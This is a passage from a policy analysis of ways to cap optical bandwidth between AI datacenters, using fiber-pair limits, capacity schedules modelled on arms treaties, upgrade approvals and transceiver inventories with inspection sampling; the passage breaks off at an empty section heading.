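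The result depends on whether the forecast is right. The table shows how much traffic the same series of caps would allow in three cases. In the last column, the owner installs the best equipment on sale in the first year, which carries 96 terabits per second per pair, and capacity then grows by 6.5 percent a year.

| Year | Pairs allowed | Capacity grows 15% a year (Tb/s) | Capacity grows 6.5% a year (Tb/s) | Replacement in the first year (Tb/s) |
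|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 17 | 1,001 | 927 | 1,632 |
| 3 | 13 | 1,012 | 804 | 1,416 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,030 | 701 | 1,235 |

If capacity grows more slowly than the regulator expected, the cap becomes 30 percent too strict within five years. If the owner replaces old equipment at once, the link exceeds the target by more than 60 percent in the first year. A cap based on the best equipment on sale would avoid that jump. It would begin at about 10 fiber pairs and fall to 8 after five years if capacity grew 6.5 percent a year.

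Fisheries have dealt with this problem for decades. Many limit the number of boats or the days each boat may fish, and those limits weaken as boats get better at finding and catching fish. SeafoodSource's *Study technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years pressuring stocks* reports on a review by Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly of more than 50 studies. They found that equipment such as satellite navigation and echo sounders raises a boat's catching power by an average of 2 percent a year. According to their university, UBC in Canada, managers who regulate fishing days usually ignore this increase.

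Growth has been faster in some fisheries. *Revision of the Northern Prawn Trawl Fishery fishing power data series* (Parker, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports a sixfold increase in fishing power since 1970 off northern Australia, or about 3.6 percent a year. The fleet has shrunk from more than 300 boats to about 52 in that time. But if each boat catches six times as much in a day, the 52 boats can catch as much as about 310 boats could in 1970.

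Some of the improvement came in jumps. Since 2008 much of the fleet has switched from two nets per boat to four, which increases the area a boat sweeps by 56 percent. *The impact of global positioning systems and plotters on fishing power* estimated that satellite navigation and electronic charts would add 12 percent to the fleet's fishing power once every boat had used them for three years. It also warned that cuts in fishing days might not have been enough to offset the gains.

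Queensland tried to correct in advance for improvements in fishing power. *Queensland Prawns and Scallops Fishing Power and Catch Rates 2004* (Queensland Department of Agriculture and Fisheries, 2006) describes a cap on trawling in the Great Barrier Reef World Heritage Area. The cap began in 2001 at about 2.26 million "effort units", which combine fishing days with the size of the boat. The state cut it by 3 percent in 2002 and again in 2003.

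The 3 percent was a working group's informed guess, based on growth in the northern prawn fishery and the assumption that Queensland's boats adopted new technology more slowly. The first measurements, published in 2003, put growth between 1989 and 1999 at 0.3 to 2.5 percent a year, depending on the species and the area. A review then proposed 1 percent. But the department later found marked increases after 1999, so the original guess may have been more accurate than it first seemed.

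Overestimating annual improvement would cause a larger error for fiber than for fishing. If a regulator cut a fishing limit by 3 percent a year when boats improved by only 1 percent, the limit would be about 18 percent too low after ten years. Estimates of growth in capacity per fiber for 2015 to 2026 range from 6.5 percent a year, counting only better transceivers, to 16 percent when wider spectrum is included. If a regulator assumed 16 percent for links whose capacity grew by 6.5 percent, the limit would allow less than half the intended bandwidth after ten years. A single rate would also be wrong for many links, since undersea cables with fixed amplifiers improve more slowly than cables on land.

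It would be safer to measure the improvement each year, as Australia does in its northern prawn fishery. Annual surveys record each boat's engines, nets and electronics. Researchers fit a statistical model to daily catches and use it to predict what a standard boat would have caught. The ratio of the actual catch to this prediction is the fleet's fishing power. Researchers need the model because a larger catch may only mean that there were more prawns. Fiber capacity is easier to measure, because a regulator can test the best transceivers and amplifiers on sale. Dividing the target bandwidth by the result gives the number of fibers to allow.

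Annual reviews don't guarantee annual changes. The TAF Committee's *Ocean Trawl Fishery Report and Determination* describes a limit on prawn trawling in New South Wales that comes up for review every fishing period. The committee set it at 542,000 units in 2019, left it there for five periods, then cut it by 10 percent in 2024. The law could avoid such delays by setting the formula itself and having a technical agency publish only the measured capacity, so that the cap would change automatically each year.

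The greatest difficulty is with fibers already in service. To go from 20 pairs to 10 in five years, an owner would have to disconnect about two pairs a year, and inspectors would have to seal the ends. An owner who kept the old equipment would lose half the link's traffic, so the rule would push every owner to upgrade. Small caps also can't shrink gradually, because a link with two pairs can only keep both or lose half its fibers.

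Queensland's older rule applied only to owners who upgraded, rather than cutting everyone's limit at once. Until 2001, an owner who wanted a more powerful boat had to buy a second license and surrender it. This slowed the growth in fishing power but left the fleet with older boats. The later rules still required owners to give up 10 percent of any effort units they transferred. Like the older rule, a fiber rule could make owners surrender fiber pairs only when they upgraded, so an owner who doubled each pair's capacity would give up half of their pairs. The regulator would need to know about every upgrade.

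### A set capacity for each type of fiber

The 1972 SALT I Interim Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a close parallel to a cap on fibers. It limited missile launchers, meaning underground silos and submarine tubes. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the agreement froze the number of silos at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite but couldn't see how many warheads were inside a missile.

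The agreement left the missiles themselves mostly unrestricted. Article IV, printed in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*, allowed "modernization and replacement" of missiles and launchers. But the two sides agreed not to enlarge their silos by more than 10 to 15 percent.

By then the United States was fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. FAS's *SALT 1* notes that the country had built no additional launchers since 1967 but gained a lead in warheads this way. A hundred missiles with three warheads each carry 300 warheads but count as a hundred launchers. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* concludes that growth in warheads seriously undercut the value of the launcher limits. New transceivers would undercut a fiber cap in the same way, by raising the capacity of each fiber.

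START I, signed in 1991, limited warheads too. Its text, in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, allowed each side 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and heavy bombers. The treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that many. The two sides listed the numbers for existing types in an accompanying document. A new type counted as carrying the largest number of warheads it had released, or practiced releasing, in a flight test.

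A country might have tested a large missile with only a few warheads to get a low warhead count, so the treaty also set a minimum count for most new types. The minimum was 40 percent of the weight the missile could carry, divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down. A missile that could carry 4,000 kilograms and whose lightest tested warhead weighed 300 kilograms would count as having at least five warheads (1,600 ÷ 300 = 5.3), even if no test had used more than three.

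A capacity schedule would work the same way for fiber. The table gives possible values for each fiber pair in each direction. The values for ordinary glass are rounded up from the roughly 96 terabits per second that the best equipment on sale carries over a few hundred kilometers, and from the capacities that Jiang and colleagues simulated for longer routes. Multiplying the ordinary-glass values by the number of cores gives the multi-core values, and multiplying them by three, the upper end of the gain estimated earlier, gives the hollow-core values.

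| Type of pair | 300 km (Tb/s) | 1,000 km (Tb/s) | 3,000 km (Tb/s) | Pairs allowed at 1,000 km under a 1 Pb/s limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary glass | 100 | 70 | 50 | 14 |
| Hollow-core | 300 | 210 | 150 | 4 |
| Four-core glass | 400 | 280 | 200 | 3 |
| 12-core glass | 1,200 | 840 | 600 | 1 |

An owner could mix fiber types. On a 1,000-kilometer route, eight ordinary pairs and two hollow-core pairs would count as 8 × 70 + 2 × 210 = 980 terabits per second, just within the limit. On a 300-kilometer route, a single 12-core pair would exceed it.

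For the length in the schedule, the regulator would have to use the longest stretch without regeneration rather than the distance between the two datacenters. If the owner regenerated the signal every 300 kilometers, a 3,000-kilometer fiber pair could carry 100 terabits per second instead of 50. The regulator would also have to revise the figure if the owner added a regeneration station.

For a new type of fiber, a published transmission experiment could take the place of the flight test. A manufacturer might avoid publishing its best results, so the schedule would also need a minimum, which could depend on the number of spatial channels and the range of wavelengths the fiber carries with low loss. A four-core strand would then count as four channels even if its owner had lit only one core.

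The schedule's capacity values would still go out of date as transceivers and amplifiers improved. START I dealt with this problem by forbidding both sides from testing or deploying a missile with more warheads than the number assigned to it, a ban mentioned in an FAS document. A capacity schedule has no such protection unless the law also restricts the equipment on each fiber.

Another option is to base the values on physical limits. By the estimate used earlier, ordinary fiber can carry at most 11.7 bits per second per hertz over 1,000 kilometers, or about 140 terabits per second across the 12 terahertz of super C and super L. The limit would then allow seven ordinary pairs instead of 14, and better transceivers alone couldn't make the 140-terabit figure too low. That figure would need revision if amplifiers for another band came on sale or the owner installed glass with lower loss. But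 owners would have to count capacity they can't yet use.

Under a treaty, the parties would negotiate the values for existing fibers and write them into an annex. A joint technical body could assign values to new types as they appeared and review the schedule every two years or so. START I had a similar body, which settled how to count missiles with a fundamentally new design. The reviews would have to cover every entry, because outdated ones can be missed. In its 2006 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security found that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" a computer threshold of 500 MTOPS while raising the others.

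Existing links could come under the schedule in stages. START I limited each side to 9,150 warheads after three years, 7,950 after five and finally 6,000 after seven. An owner with 28 ordinary pairs on a 1,000-kilometer route would count as having nearly 2 petabits per second of capacity and could disconnect half the pairs over a similar period. After that, the number of pairs would change only when the schedule changed.

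### Installed, configured or measured bandwidth

A bandwidth cap also has to specify whether it limits installed capacity, configured capacity or traffic. Suppose a fiber pair has 48 transceivers at each end, and each can send 1.6 terabits per second. The pair's installed capacity is 76.8 terabits per second. If the operator has set each transceiver to 800 gigabits per second, its configured capacity is 38.4 terabits per second. Its traffic might average 10 terabits per second.

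Measured traffic is closest to what the regulator wants to limit, but averages can hide a training run. In Epoch AI's design, each link sends its data in one short burst per step, so its peak is 5.3 petabits per second but its average is 0.24. A limit of 1 petabit per second on the hourly average wouldn't slow the run. The meter would have to measure traffic over intervals of a few milliseconds. It would also have to be outside the owner's control, unlike Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor.

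Configured capacity is easier to check, since an inspector could read the settings on each transceiver, but an operator could change those settings remotely as soon as the inspector left. START I had a similar problem with missiles that carried fewer warheads than they had room for. The treaty let each side lower the number of warheads counted for some existing missile types, by up to 1,250 warheads in total. In many cases, the country first had to destroy and replace the platform that held the warheads. By the same logic, a transceiver running at half speed should count at full speed unless the owner has permanently disabled the faster settings.

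New START, the 2010 treaty that replaced START I, came closer to measuring actual warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that the treaty's limit of 1,550 covered the actual number of warheads on deployed missiles, but counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. START I had counted each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten. A similar aircraft could therefore count as ten times as many warheads under one treaty as under the other, and negotiators of a bandwidth cap would have as much room to change its effect through the counting rules.

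Installed capacity is probably the best measure for a bandwidth cap. An inspector can count the transceivers at each end and look up their maximum rates, without using a meter or trusting the operator's settings. A cap on installed capacity would penalize owners who keep spare capacity in case a cable breaks, as Southern Cross did with its ring, so the rule might allow a backup route that stays disconnected until the main one fails.

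A shrinking fiber cap or a capacity schedule assumes a capacity for every fiber whatever equipment is attached, so it needs none of these three measurements. This is simpler, but owners must count headroom they may never use. Installed capacity excludes this headroom. However, it can double in the time it takes a technician to replace the transceivers, so an annual inspection could miss many months of extra traffic.

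## Requiring approval before equipment is upgraded

A regulator could require owners to get approval before upgrading equipment, so that a link's capacity doesn't rise between inspections without its consent. On a start date, inspectors would record the fibers on each route, the amplifiers and transceivers attached to them, and the settings in use. After that, the owner would need approval for any change that raises the number of bits per second the link can carry. If the number of fibers were also capped, this rule would prevent owners from using each better product to get more capacity from the same fibers without approval.

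### Changes that would need approval

New cable is the hardest change to hide because it takes permits, crews and usually a trench. Work on amplifiers is less obvious, but it happens at known sites along the route. If the amplifiers already cover the L-band, however, the owner can start using that band without visiting the sites.

The rule should also cover new regeneration stations along the route. *Transmission-Aware Bandwidth Variable Transceiver Allocation in DWDM Optical Networks* (2022) models a 17-node German network and finds that regeneration can cut the spectrum needed for the same traffic by up to half. The owner could fill the freed spectrum with more traffic, so a rule that covered only amplifiers would allow a large upgrade without approval.

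New transceivers are harder to notice because technicians install them indoors. According to Ciena's *WaveLogic 6 Extreme*, the company's 1.6-terabit transceivers work in its existing equipment platforms. The racks would look much the same after an upgrade, so an inspector would have to read model and serial numbers.

A change of software settings involves no new hardware at all.

### Upgrades made in software

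Many current transceivers are programmable. *Enabling Software Defined Optical Networks* (2024) describes a design that lets an operator change the data rate, the modulation format (the set of signal combinations) and the error correction. Some transceivers also have an adjustable symbol rate and channel width.

Take a transceiver that runs at 200 gigabaud and can carry up to 4 useful bits per symbol in each polarization. The operator first sets it to 2 bits, then to 4:

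200 × 2 × 2 polarizations = 800 Gb/s

200 × 4 × 2 polarizations = 1,600 Gb/s

Both settings use the same 200 gigahertz of spectrum per wavelength. With 24 wavelengths in the C-band, switching from the slower setting to the faster one would double a fiber's capacity from 19.2 to 38.4 terabits per second. The faster setting needs a cleaner signal, so it wouldn't work on every route, but it often would on a link of a few hundred kilometers.

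Operators gain less from software when they already use the fastest setting a route supports. *On the Benefits of Rate-Adaptive Transceivers* (2023) simulates national and continental networks and finds that transceivers with more finely spaced settings could carry the same traffic over up to 20 percent fewer optical connections, equivalent to up to 25 percent more traffic per connection. These results come from a planning study, not from upgrades on working links, so it's hard to say how much capacity operators gain in practice.

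If only new hardware required approval, such gains would become much more common. An owner could install fast transceivers before the rule takes effect, run them at half speed, and double the traffic later without approval. The rule should therefore require approval for any increase in capacity, whether from hardware or software, including switching on a spare transceiver that is already plugged in.

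Inspectors could detect some software changes without relying on the owner's records. A spectrum analyzer would show a faster symbol rate, because it widens the signal. Sending more bits per symbol doesn't widen the signal, but in dedicated transmission equipment, doubling a wavelength's data rate requires twice as much data from the routers, usually through extra short cables that an inspector could count. Pluggable modules sit directly in the router and have no such cables, so an inspector would depend mostly on management logs to check them.

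### One application, from filing to decision

Suppose 20 pairs of ordinary fiber join two AI datacenters 160 kilometers apart, with one amplifier hut halfway. Each pair carries 64 wavelengths of 400 gigabits per second in the C-band, so the link carries 512 terabits per second each way. The law caps the link at 1 petabit (1,000 terabits) per second each way. The operator wants to move to 800-gigabit wavelengths.

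How much capacity the link would gain depends on the equipment and the bands the operator chooses:

| Equipment | Wavelengths per pair | Capacity per pair (Tb/s) | All 20 pairs (Tb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400G pluggable, C-band (now) | 64 | 25.6 | 512 |
| 800G pluggable, C-band | 32 | 25.6 | 512 |
| 800G embedded, C-band, 100-gigahertz channels | 48 | 38.4 | 768 |
| 800G pluggable, C-band and L-band | 64 | 51.2 | 1,024 |

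With pluggable modules in the C-band alone, the upgrade adds no capacity, because each wavelength carries data twice as fast but takes up twice as much spectrum. The operator would save power and space, and the regulator could approve the change immediately.

The operator instead applies to use both bands. It declares the length and type of the fiber, the width and number of the channels, and the models of the new amplifiers. For each transceiver, it gives the serial number, software version and fastest available setting. It also lists everyone who can change those settings remotely. In August, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar record for undersea cables, covering who can remotely access or modify the equipment at their ends (FDD, 2026).

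The regulator calculates the new capacity at the fastest setting each transceiver has:

20 × 64 × 0.8 = 1,024 Tb/s

This is 24 terabits per second over the ceiling. The regulator could approve the L-band on 19 pairs and keep the last pair on the C-band alone:

19 × 51.2 + 25.6 = 998.4 Tb/s

The regulator would have refused an application to install 1.6-terabit transceivers set to 800 gigabits, because it would have counted them at full speed. Across both bands, 48 of them per pair would give 1,536 terabits per second.

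With the approved upgrade, exchanging gradients would lengthen the training of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model by about 25 percent instead of 47, if the chips wait during each exchange.

Before deciding, an inspector confirms that the existing equipment matches the record. The whole review might take six weeks. After installation, and before the new wavelengths carry traffic, the inspector returns to check that each site has 1,248 new modules (19 × 64 + 32) and that the old ones are gone. The last pair should have no L-band amplifiers in the hut.

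The inspector then compares the settings on each module with the management system's log, which should show every change, when it happened and who made it. The owner would need to explain any gap in the log, or any faster setting that lasted only a few days. Because the owner could edit a stored log, the regulator should receive a copy of each entry as the system creates it. Ciena's transceivers already stream measurements of network conditions, so sending data out continuously is technically feasible. But the owner's software would still produce the log entries, so the regulator would need surprise visits to check their accuracy.

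### American rules for undersea cables

The United States already reviews some changes to undersea cables. Under the FCC's 2025 order, a cable's licensees need approval before they add a landing point or another licensee (Federal Register, 2025). To connect two licensed cables at sea, they must give 90 days' notice, and consent is automatic unless the FCC objects within 60 days. The rules on such changes took effect on July 8, 2026 (FCC, 2026).

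The Code of Federal Regulations requires applicants to declare the number of fiber pairs and the design capacity of each segment. Licensees then file capacity reports every year. The regulations require an application for new landing points, new segments and "other like material changes", but they don't list upgrades to the transceivers on shore.

In June 2026 the FCC extended licensing to companies that own or operate this shore equipment, which it considers one of the most vulnerable parts of the network. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* explains that the order also bans main equipment made by companies that foreign adversaries control.

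Separate security agreements can go further. Hawaiki, which operates a cable between the United States, Australia and New Zealand, gave the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense a list of its main equipment, with the model or version number of the hardware and software (Hawaiki, 2019). It must give at least ten business days' notice of any maintenance, repair or replacement that modifies this equipment. The government has 30 business days from the notice to object. If it does, Hawaiki can't expand the equipment or enhance its capabilities until the two sides resolve the objection or the government gives written permission.

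These rules protect national security but do not limit capacity. A licensee that buys from approved suppliers can multiply a cable's traffic, and the FCC may learn of it only from the next annual report. The Hawaiki agreement is a closer model for an upgrade rule, but its timing would need to change because Hawaiki can install equipment after ten business days, while the government has another 20 to object. A faster link could therefore carry a month of training traffic before anyone stopped it. The agreement also treats some network management software as main equipment, but it doesn't make clear whether changing a setting counts as a modification.

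### Repairs and security fixes

Telecom reviews can take about seven months, which is too long to wait to replace a broken transceiver. Applications from companies with foreign owners may go to Team Telecom, a group of US agencies that checks them for security risks. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Formalizes Foreign Investment Reviews* (2020) reports that Team Telecom's review can take 120 days plus another 90, counted only from when the agencies consider the applicant's answers complete.

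The rule should exempt replacement equipment that uses the same bands as the old equipment and has no higher top speed. Hawaiki can ask the government to waive advance notice for urgent repairs. If earlier notice is impracticable, it reports the repairs within ten business days afterwards. An upgrade rule could use the same deadline.

The exemption becomes harder to apply when the old model is no longer on sale. An owner might have to replace an 800-gigabit transceiver with a 1.6-terabit one. The regulator could allow this if the owner disconnected a second 800-gigabit transceiver, which would leave total capacity unchanged. The exemption is also hard to apply to a software update that both fixes a security flaw and adds a faster setting. The owner should install the update at once and report the new setting, which would stay off until the regulator approved it.

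Planned upgrades would still take longer. The Southern Cross cable had eight major expansions in about 12 years, or one every 18 months, so a seven-month review would take up more than a third of the time between expansions. But Team Telecom examines who owns and controls a cable, which is harder to determine than how much data its equipment can carry. Six weeks seems realistic for reviewing most applications to increase capacity.

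The paperwork would cost little compared with the equipment. The FCC estimates that preparing an application for a new or renewed cable license costs $54,400 in staff time. At an assumed $5,000 each, the 2,496 modules in the example would cost about $12.5 million. The number of applications also looks manageable. If each of the 23 links in Epoch AI's ring needed an upgrade every 18 months, the regulator would receive about 15 applications a year, compared with the 38 a year the FCC expects for undersea cables.

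### Upgrades made before the start date

Owners would have months of warning before a law or treaty took effect, and could use the time to install the best equipment on sale. The inspectors should therefore record both the lit capacity of each link and its potential capacity with the equipment already installed. If the link in the example had 1.6-terabit transceivers running at half speed in the C-band, its lit capacity would be 384 terabits per second and its potential capacity would be 768.

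The owner should need approval to use more than the lit capacity. If the regulator treated the potential capacity as already approved, owners would have a reason to buy early. Recording the potential capacity is still useful because it shows on which links an owner could break the rule fastest, and those links need the most inspections.

An owner could also light everything before the start date. To prevent this, the law could base the record on an earlier date, such as the day governments announced the negotiations. Reconstructing a link's state on that date would require purchase records and old logs, some of which would be missing.

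### Approvals that become routine

A regulator who must approve each upgrade still needs a rule for when to refuse. Each upgrade may look modest, but five successive increases of 15 percent would double a link's capacity. The American export threshold for computers also rose through a series of separate decisions.

A numerical ceiling would make this less likely, because the regulator would compare the link's total capacity with a fixed figure instead of judging each increase by itself. In the example, the regulator refused the L-band on one pair only because the total would have exceeded the ceiling. An approval rule would probably only delay growth unless it was combined with a ceiling, which would let the regulator enforce a bandwidth cap before the extra traffic starts.

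The rule should also not grant consent automatically when a deadline passes. The FCC's 60-day deadline suits notices that rarely raise concerns, but in a capacity rule it would approve upgrades by default whenever the regulator had a backlog.

### Ordinary cloud traffic on the same fibers

Many AI datacenters also serve cloud customers, whose traffic may share fibers with training runs. An approval rule would slow upgrades for both. Industry already objects to lighter rules. In August, INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association for internet and network companies, asked the FCC to adopt no further rules for owners of shore equipment until the FCC had finished a planned survey to identify them. An upgrade rule would at least begin with such a survey, because inspectors have to record what equipment is in place when the rule takes effect.

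As with a bandwidth cap, the conflict would grow with demand. The owner could also train models using any capacity approved for customers, at least when customers needed less.

The regulator could exempt separate fibers that carry customer traffic from each site to a commercial exchange, but would have to monitor them for training data sent between the sites through the exchange. Without this exemption, an owner whose link had reached its limit would have to move some customers to other sites or accept slower training.

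## Capping the optical equipment installed at each site

A regulator could cap the long-distance transceivers at each AI datacenter instead of reviewing upgrades one at a time. The cap could limit either their number or their total data rate, and the owner could replace equipment without approval as long as the site stayed under the cap. As equipment improves, a cap on the number of transceivers would loosen faster than a cap on fibers, while a cap on their total data rate wouldn't loosen at all.

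### Transceivers or bits per second

Each wavelength needs a transceiver at each end of the link. Epoch AI's training network needs 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second each way between neighboring sites. With 800-gigabit transceivers, each end of a link therefore needs:

6,000,000 ÷ 800 = 7,500 transceivers

The table repeats this for other rates. The last column shows how much traffic a cap of 7,500 transceivers would allow.

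| Rate of each transceiver | Needed at each end for 6 Pb/s | Traffic each way with 7,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100G | 60,000 | 0.75 Pb/s |
| 400G | 15,000 | 3 Pb/s |
| 800G | 7,500 | 6 Pb/s |
| 1.6T | 3,750 | 12 Pb/s |

If a regulator wants to limit a link to 1 petabit per second and the owner uses 400G modules, the regulator would cap the number of modules at 2,500. The owner could then replace them with 1.6T modules and raise the traffic to 4 petabits per second without breaking the rule. At that speed, exchanging gradients would lengthen the training of Epoch AI's model by about 7 percent instead of about 25 percent.

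The top rate per wavelength doubled every 3.7 years between 2015 and 2026, but transceivers alone took 11 years to double a fiber's capacity. The next doubling may come sooner. Operators began installing 800G pluggable modules in large numbers in 2026, and Cignal AI, a market research firm, expects 1.6T modules in 2027. Bill Gartner, who runs Cisco's optics business, thinks 2028 is more likely, according to *Cisco Systems Sees AI Fueling Optics Growth as Hyperscaler Demand Ramps Up*, an automated MarketBeat news report.

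The owner would need more fiber to use the faster modules, because each wavelength would take up more spectrum. In the C-band, 2,500 wavelengths fit on 40 fiber pairs at 400G but need at least 125 pairs at 1.6T. This wouldn't limit the owner for long, since adding a pair to a new cable costs only about $57 per kilometer. A law that capped both fibers and transceivers would prevent the owner from adding the fiber needed for faster modules.

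A cap on total rated bits per second avoids the problem. Under a cap of 1 petabit per second, the owner could keep 2,500 modules of 400G, 1,250 of 800G or 625 of 1.6T. It limits bandwidth by installed capacity, for each site instead of each link. Each site in Epoch AI's ring has two neighbors, so a site allowed 2 petabits per second could give each neighbor half or use all of it to reach one.

Distance complicates both versions, because modules can't run at their highest rates over the longest links. Optical Connections (2026) reports that 800G pluggable modules run at full speed over up to 1,700 kilometers and at 400 gigabits per second over up to 3,000. Counted at their top rate, 1,250 of these modules would total 1 petabit per second, but on a 3,000-kilometer link they would carry only half that. The regulator could count them at the lower rate, but the owner could then move them to a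 shorter link and double their traffic. Counting every module at its top rate is safer, though it makes the cap twice as strict on the longest routes.

### What to include in the count

"Long-distance transceiver" is hard to define. The rule could count coherent modules, since nearly all long-distance transceivers use coherent optics today, but that count would miss some links between sites. Short-reach modules could join the two sites in Epoch AI's design that are only about 300 meters apart. An owner could also use short-reach modules to connect a site to a telephone company's nearby building and keep the coherent equipment there.

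Coherent optics may also move inside datacenters. Cignal AI's *3Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways* mentions a custom 2.4-terabit coherent design for Google's optical switches. A cap would therefore work better if it counted every transceiver whose light leaves the site, whatever its type.

Spare modules should count toward the cap too, because a technician can install one in about a minute. An owner with a few thousand on a shelf could add petabits per second soon after the inspectors left. But modules fail, so the owner needs some replacements on hand. A 2 percent allowance on 1,250 modules would be 25 spares, which could add at most 20 terabits per second. Inspectors could seal the spares in a cabinet and check the seal on each visit.

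Modules running below their top rate should still count at that rate, as they would under an approval rule. The inventory should also record software versions, because Cisco (2026) advertises on-site firmware updates.

The total should exclude amplifiers, because they have no data rate of their own and mostly sit along the route. Recording them is still useful for checking the number of modules declared. For example, a route with amplifiers for 20 fiber pairs in both the C-band and the L-band has room for 1,280 wavelengths of 800 gigabits per second each. If its owner declared only 300 modules, they would need to explain the difference.

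Line equipment can also look like a transceiver, so an inspector who counted occupied slots could get the wrong total. In September 2026 Coherent announced a system for the full C-band that fits in the same slot as an ordinary transceiver, according to Insider Monkey's *Coherent (COHR) Squeezes Key Optical Network Gear Into a Plug-In Module*.

### Line cards and pluggable modules

Few companies make large line cards, which hold embedded transceivers, so a regulator could fairly easily learn where most of the cards went by asking the manufacturers. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) reports that six vendors shipped nearly 100,000 embedded modules of 1.2 terabits or more in 2025. Huawei, Ciena, Nokia and ZTE together received more than 80 percent of the revenue from optical transport systems, according to Signal Integrity Journal's *Optical Transport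 Equipment Market Forecast to Grow 16 Percent in 2026*.

Pluggable modules are harder to cap. Verdict's *Cisco PONC EMEA 2026* explains that they use the same case shapes as the short-reach modules inside a datacenter, which are far more common. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped over 42 million short-reach modules running at 400 gigabits per second or faster in 2025, and almost 20 million in the first quarter of 2026.

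The best available figure for 400G coherent pluggables covers one manufacturer, Acacia, which is Cisco's coherent optics business. Acacia's *Expands Coherent Pluggable Portfolio with New Bright QSFP28 100ZR Module* lists 750,000 ports at 400G and 25,000 at 800G. These seem to be totals from each product's launch to March 2026.

Optical Connections estimates several thousand 800G units for 2025 and more than 100,000 for 2026. Cignal AI's *800G Coherent Pluggable Shipments to Exceed $1B Revenue in 2026* (2025) forecast over 200,000 for 2026, worth over $1 billion, or roughly $5,000 each. Cignal AI's *WDM Pluggable Optics Revenue to Reach $7.5 Billion by 2030* (2026) gives $100 million for longer-range 800G modules in 2025, which is about 20,000 modules at that price. Optical Connections' figure for 2025 is therefore probably too low, especially since Acacia alone had shipped 25,000 by March.

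These numbers are small enough that a very large network would stand out in sales records. Epoch AI's ring would need 345,000 modules of 800G, more than the worldwide forecast for 2026. A single link of 1 petabit per second would be much easier to miss, because it needs only 2,500 modules, or about 1 percent of that forecast. Large networks will also become harder to spot as production grows. Cignal AI's summary of a Nokia event describes 800G modules as "ramping toward millions of units".

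It may be better to start a register with the signal-processing chip inside each coherent module. Acacia and Marvell dominated the market for these chips at 400G, though Cignal AI expects more competition at 800G, where Cisco, Ciena and Nokia will share the early orders from Meta. A regulator would still deal with far fewer chip designers than sellers of finished modules.

### Checking an inventory

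Sales records would show who bought the modules but often not where they went, because a company with many datacenters can buy in bulk and distribute them later. Records of switch sales wouldn't help much, because more than 80 percent of revenue comes from modules that operators buy separately, according to Cignal AI's *Introducing the Pluggable Applications Forecast* (2026). The maker of a route's amplifiers may not know where the modules are either. Gartner said that 70 percent of the coherent module deployments Cisco had managed for large customers ran over other companies' line systems.

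A regulator could also count some modules twice, because manufacturers sell part of their output to equipment companies that resell it. Cignal AI leaves out the earlier sale to avoid this. The regulator might also miss modules sold before the rule took effect or by a foreign reseller.

For now, shortages would give a regulator plenty of time to learn about new orders before the equipment arrives. IEEE ComSoc's *Optical Transport Market +24% in Q3 2026 due to Hyperscaler Cloud Demand* reports that suppliers of optical systems are quoting delivery dates as late as 2028.

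Serial numbers would connect each sale to a site. If the law required owners to register every module and report every move, an inspector who found a module at the wrong site would have clear evidence of a violation. But serial numbers wouldn't help inspectors find unregistered modules, and an owner could copy a valid label onto another module.

The switches can supply much of the inventory automatically. Most modern modules follow the Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS), which IEEE ComSoc's *OIF Launches 7 New Projects Targeting 448G Electrical Interfaces* describes as a common way for modules to report their capabilities and status to the equipment they plug into. The module's memory also holds its maker, model and serial number. Software could list thousands of modules in minutes. But the list would leave out spares on a shelf and modules in any switch the owner disconnected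 beforehand. Some entries could also be false, since resellers already rewrite this memory to make modules work in other companies' switches.

Inspectors would therefore need to compare a sample of modules with the list. If a share f of the modules is undeclared or mislabeled and the inspector checks n at random, the chance of missing all of them is:

**(1 − f)ⁿ**

If 1 percent of the declarations are false, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 5 percent chance of finding no false ones (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Hidden modules are harder to find among short-reach ones. Suppose a site has 500,000 modules, and 1,500 of them are undeclared 800G coherent modules. Those 1,500 could carry 1.2 petabits per second, more than the whole limit in the example, but they are only 0.3 percent of the total, so the inspector would have to check about 1,000 modules to have a 95 percent chance of finding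 at least one.

Inspectors would work faster if they started where the cables enter the building and traced each fiber back through its multiplexer to the modules, because all the light leaving the site passes through that entry point. But even a perfect inspection would miss modules that the owner plugged in the next day.

### Cost, intrusion and error compared with counting fibers

In Epoch AI's design, each site has 15,000 modules of 800G and about 120 fiber pairs to each of its two neighbors, or 480 strands in all. The table is based on an assumed one minute to check each strand or module by hand.

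| | Counting fibers | Counting modules |
|---|---|---|
| Items at one site | 480 strands | 15,000 modules |
| Time to check all of them | 8 hours | 250 hours |
| Access needed | cable entrance | switch rooms, switch software and purchase records |
| Capacity implied by a correct count | 2.3 to 23 Pb/s | 12 Pb/s |

The extra labor would cost little compared with the equipment. At $100 an hour, 250 hours would cost $25,000, while the modules would cost about $75 million at $5,000 each. A more serious drawback is that inspections would be intrusive. Inspectors would see how the company had arranged its network and whose equipment it had bought, which many companies treat as trade secrets, though the inspectors wouldn't need to read any data.

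Counting optical modules would give the regulator a much better estimate of capacity than counting fibers. Even with a perfect count of fibers, capacity could vary tenfold depending on whether they are connected to early coherent equipment or the best on sale. An inventory that missed 5 percent of the modules would be off by only about 5 percent.

### Ordinary cloud and telephone traffic

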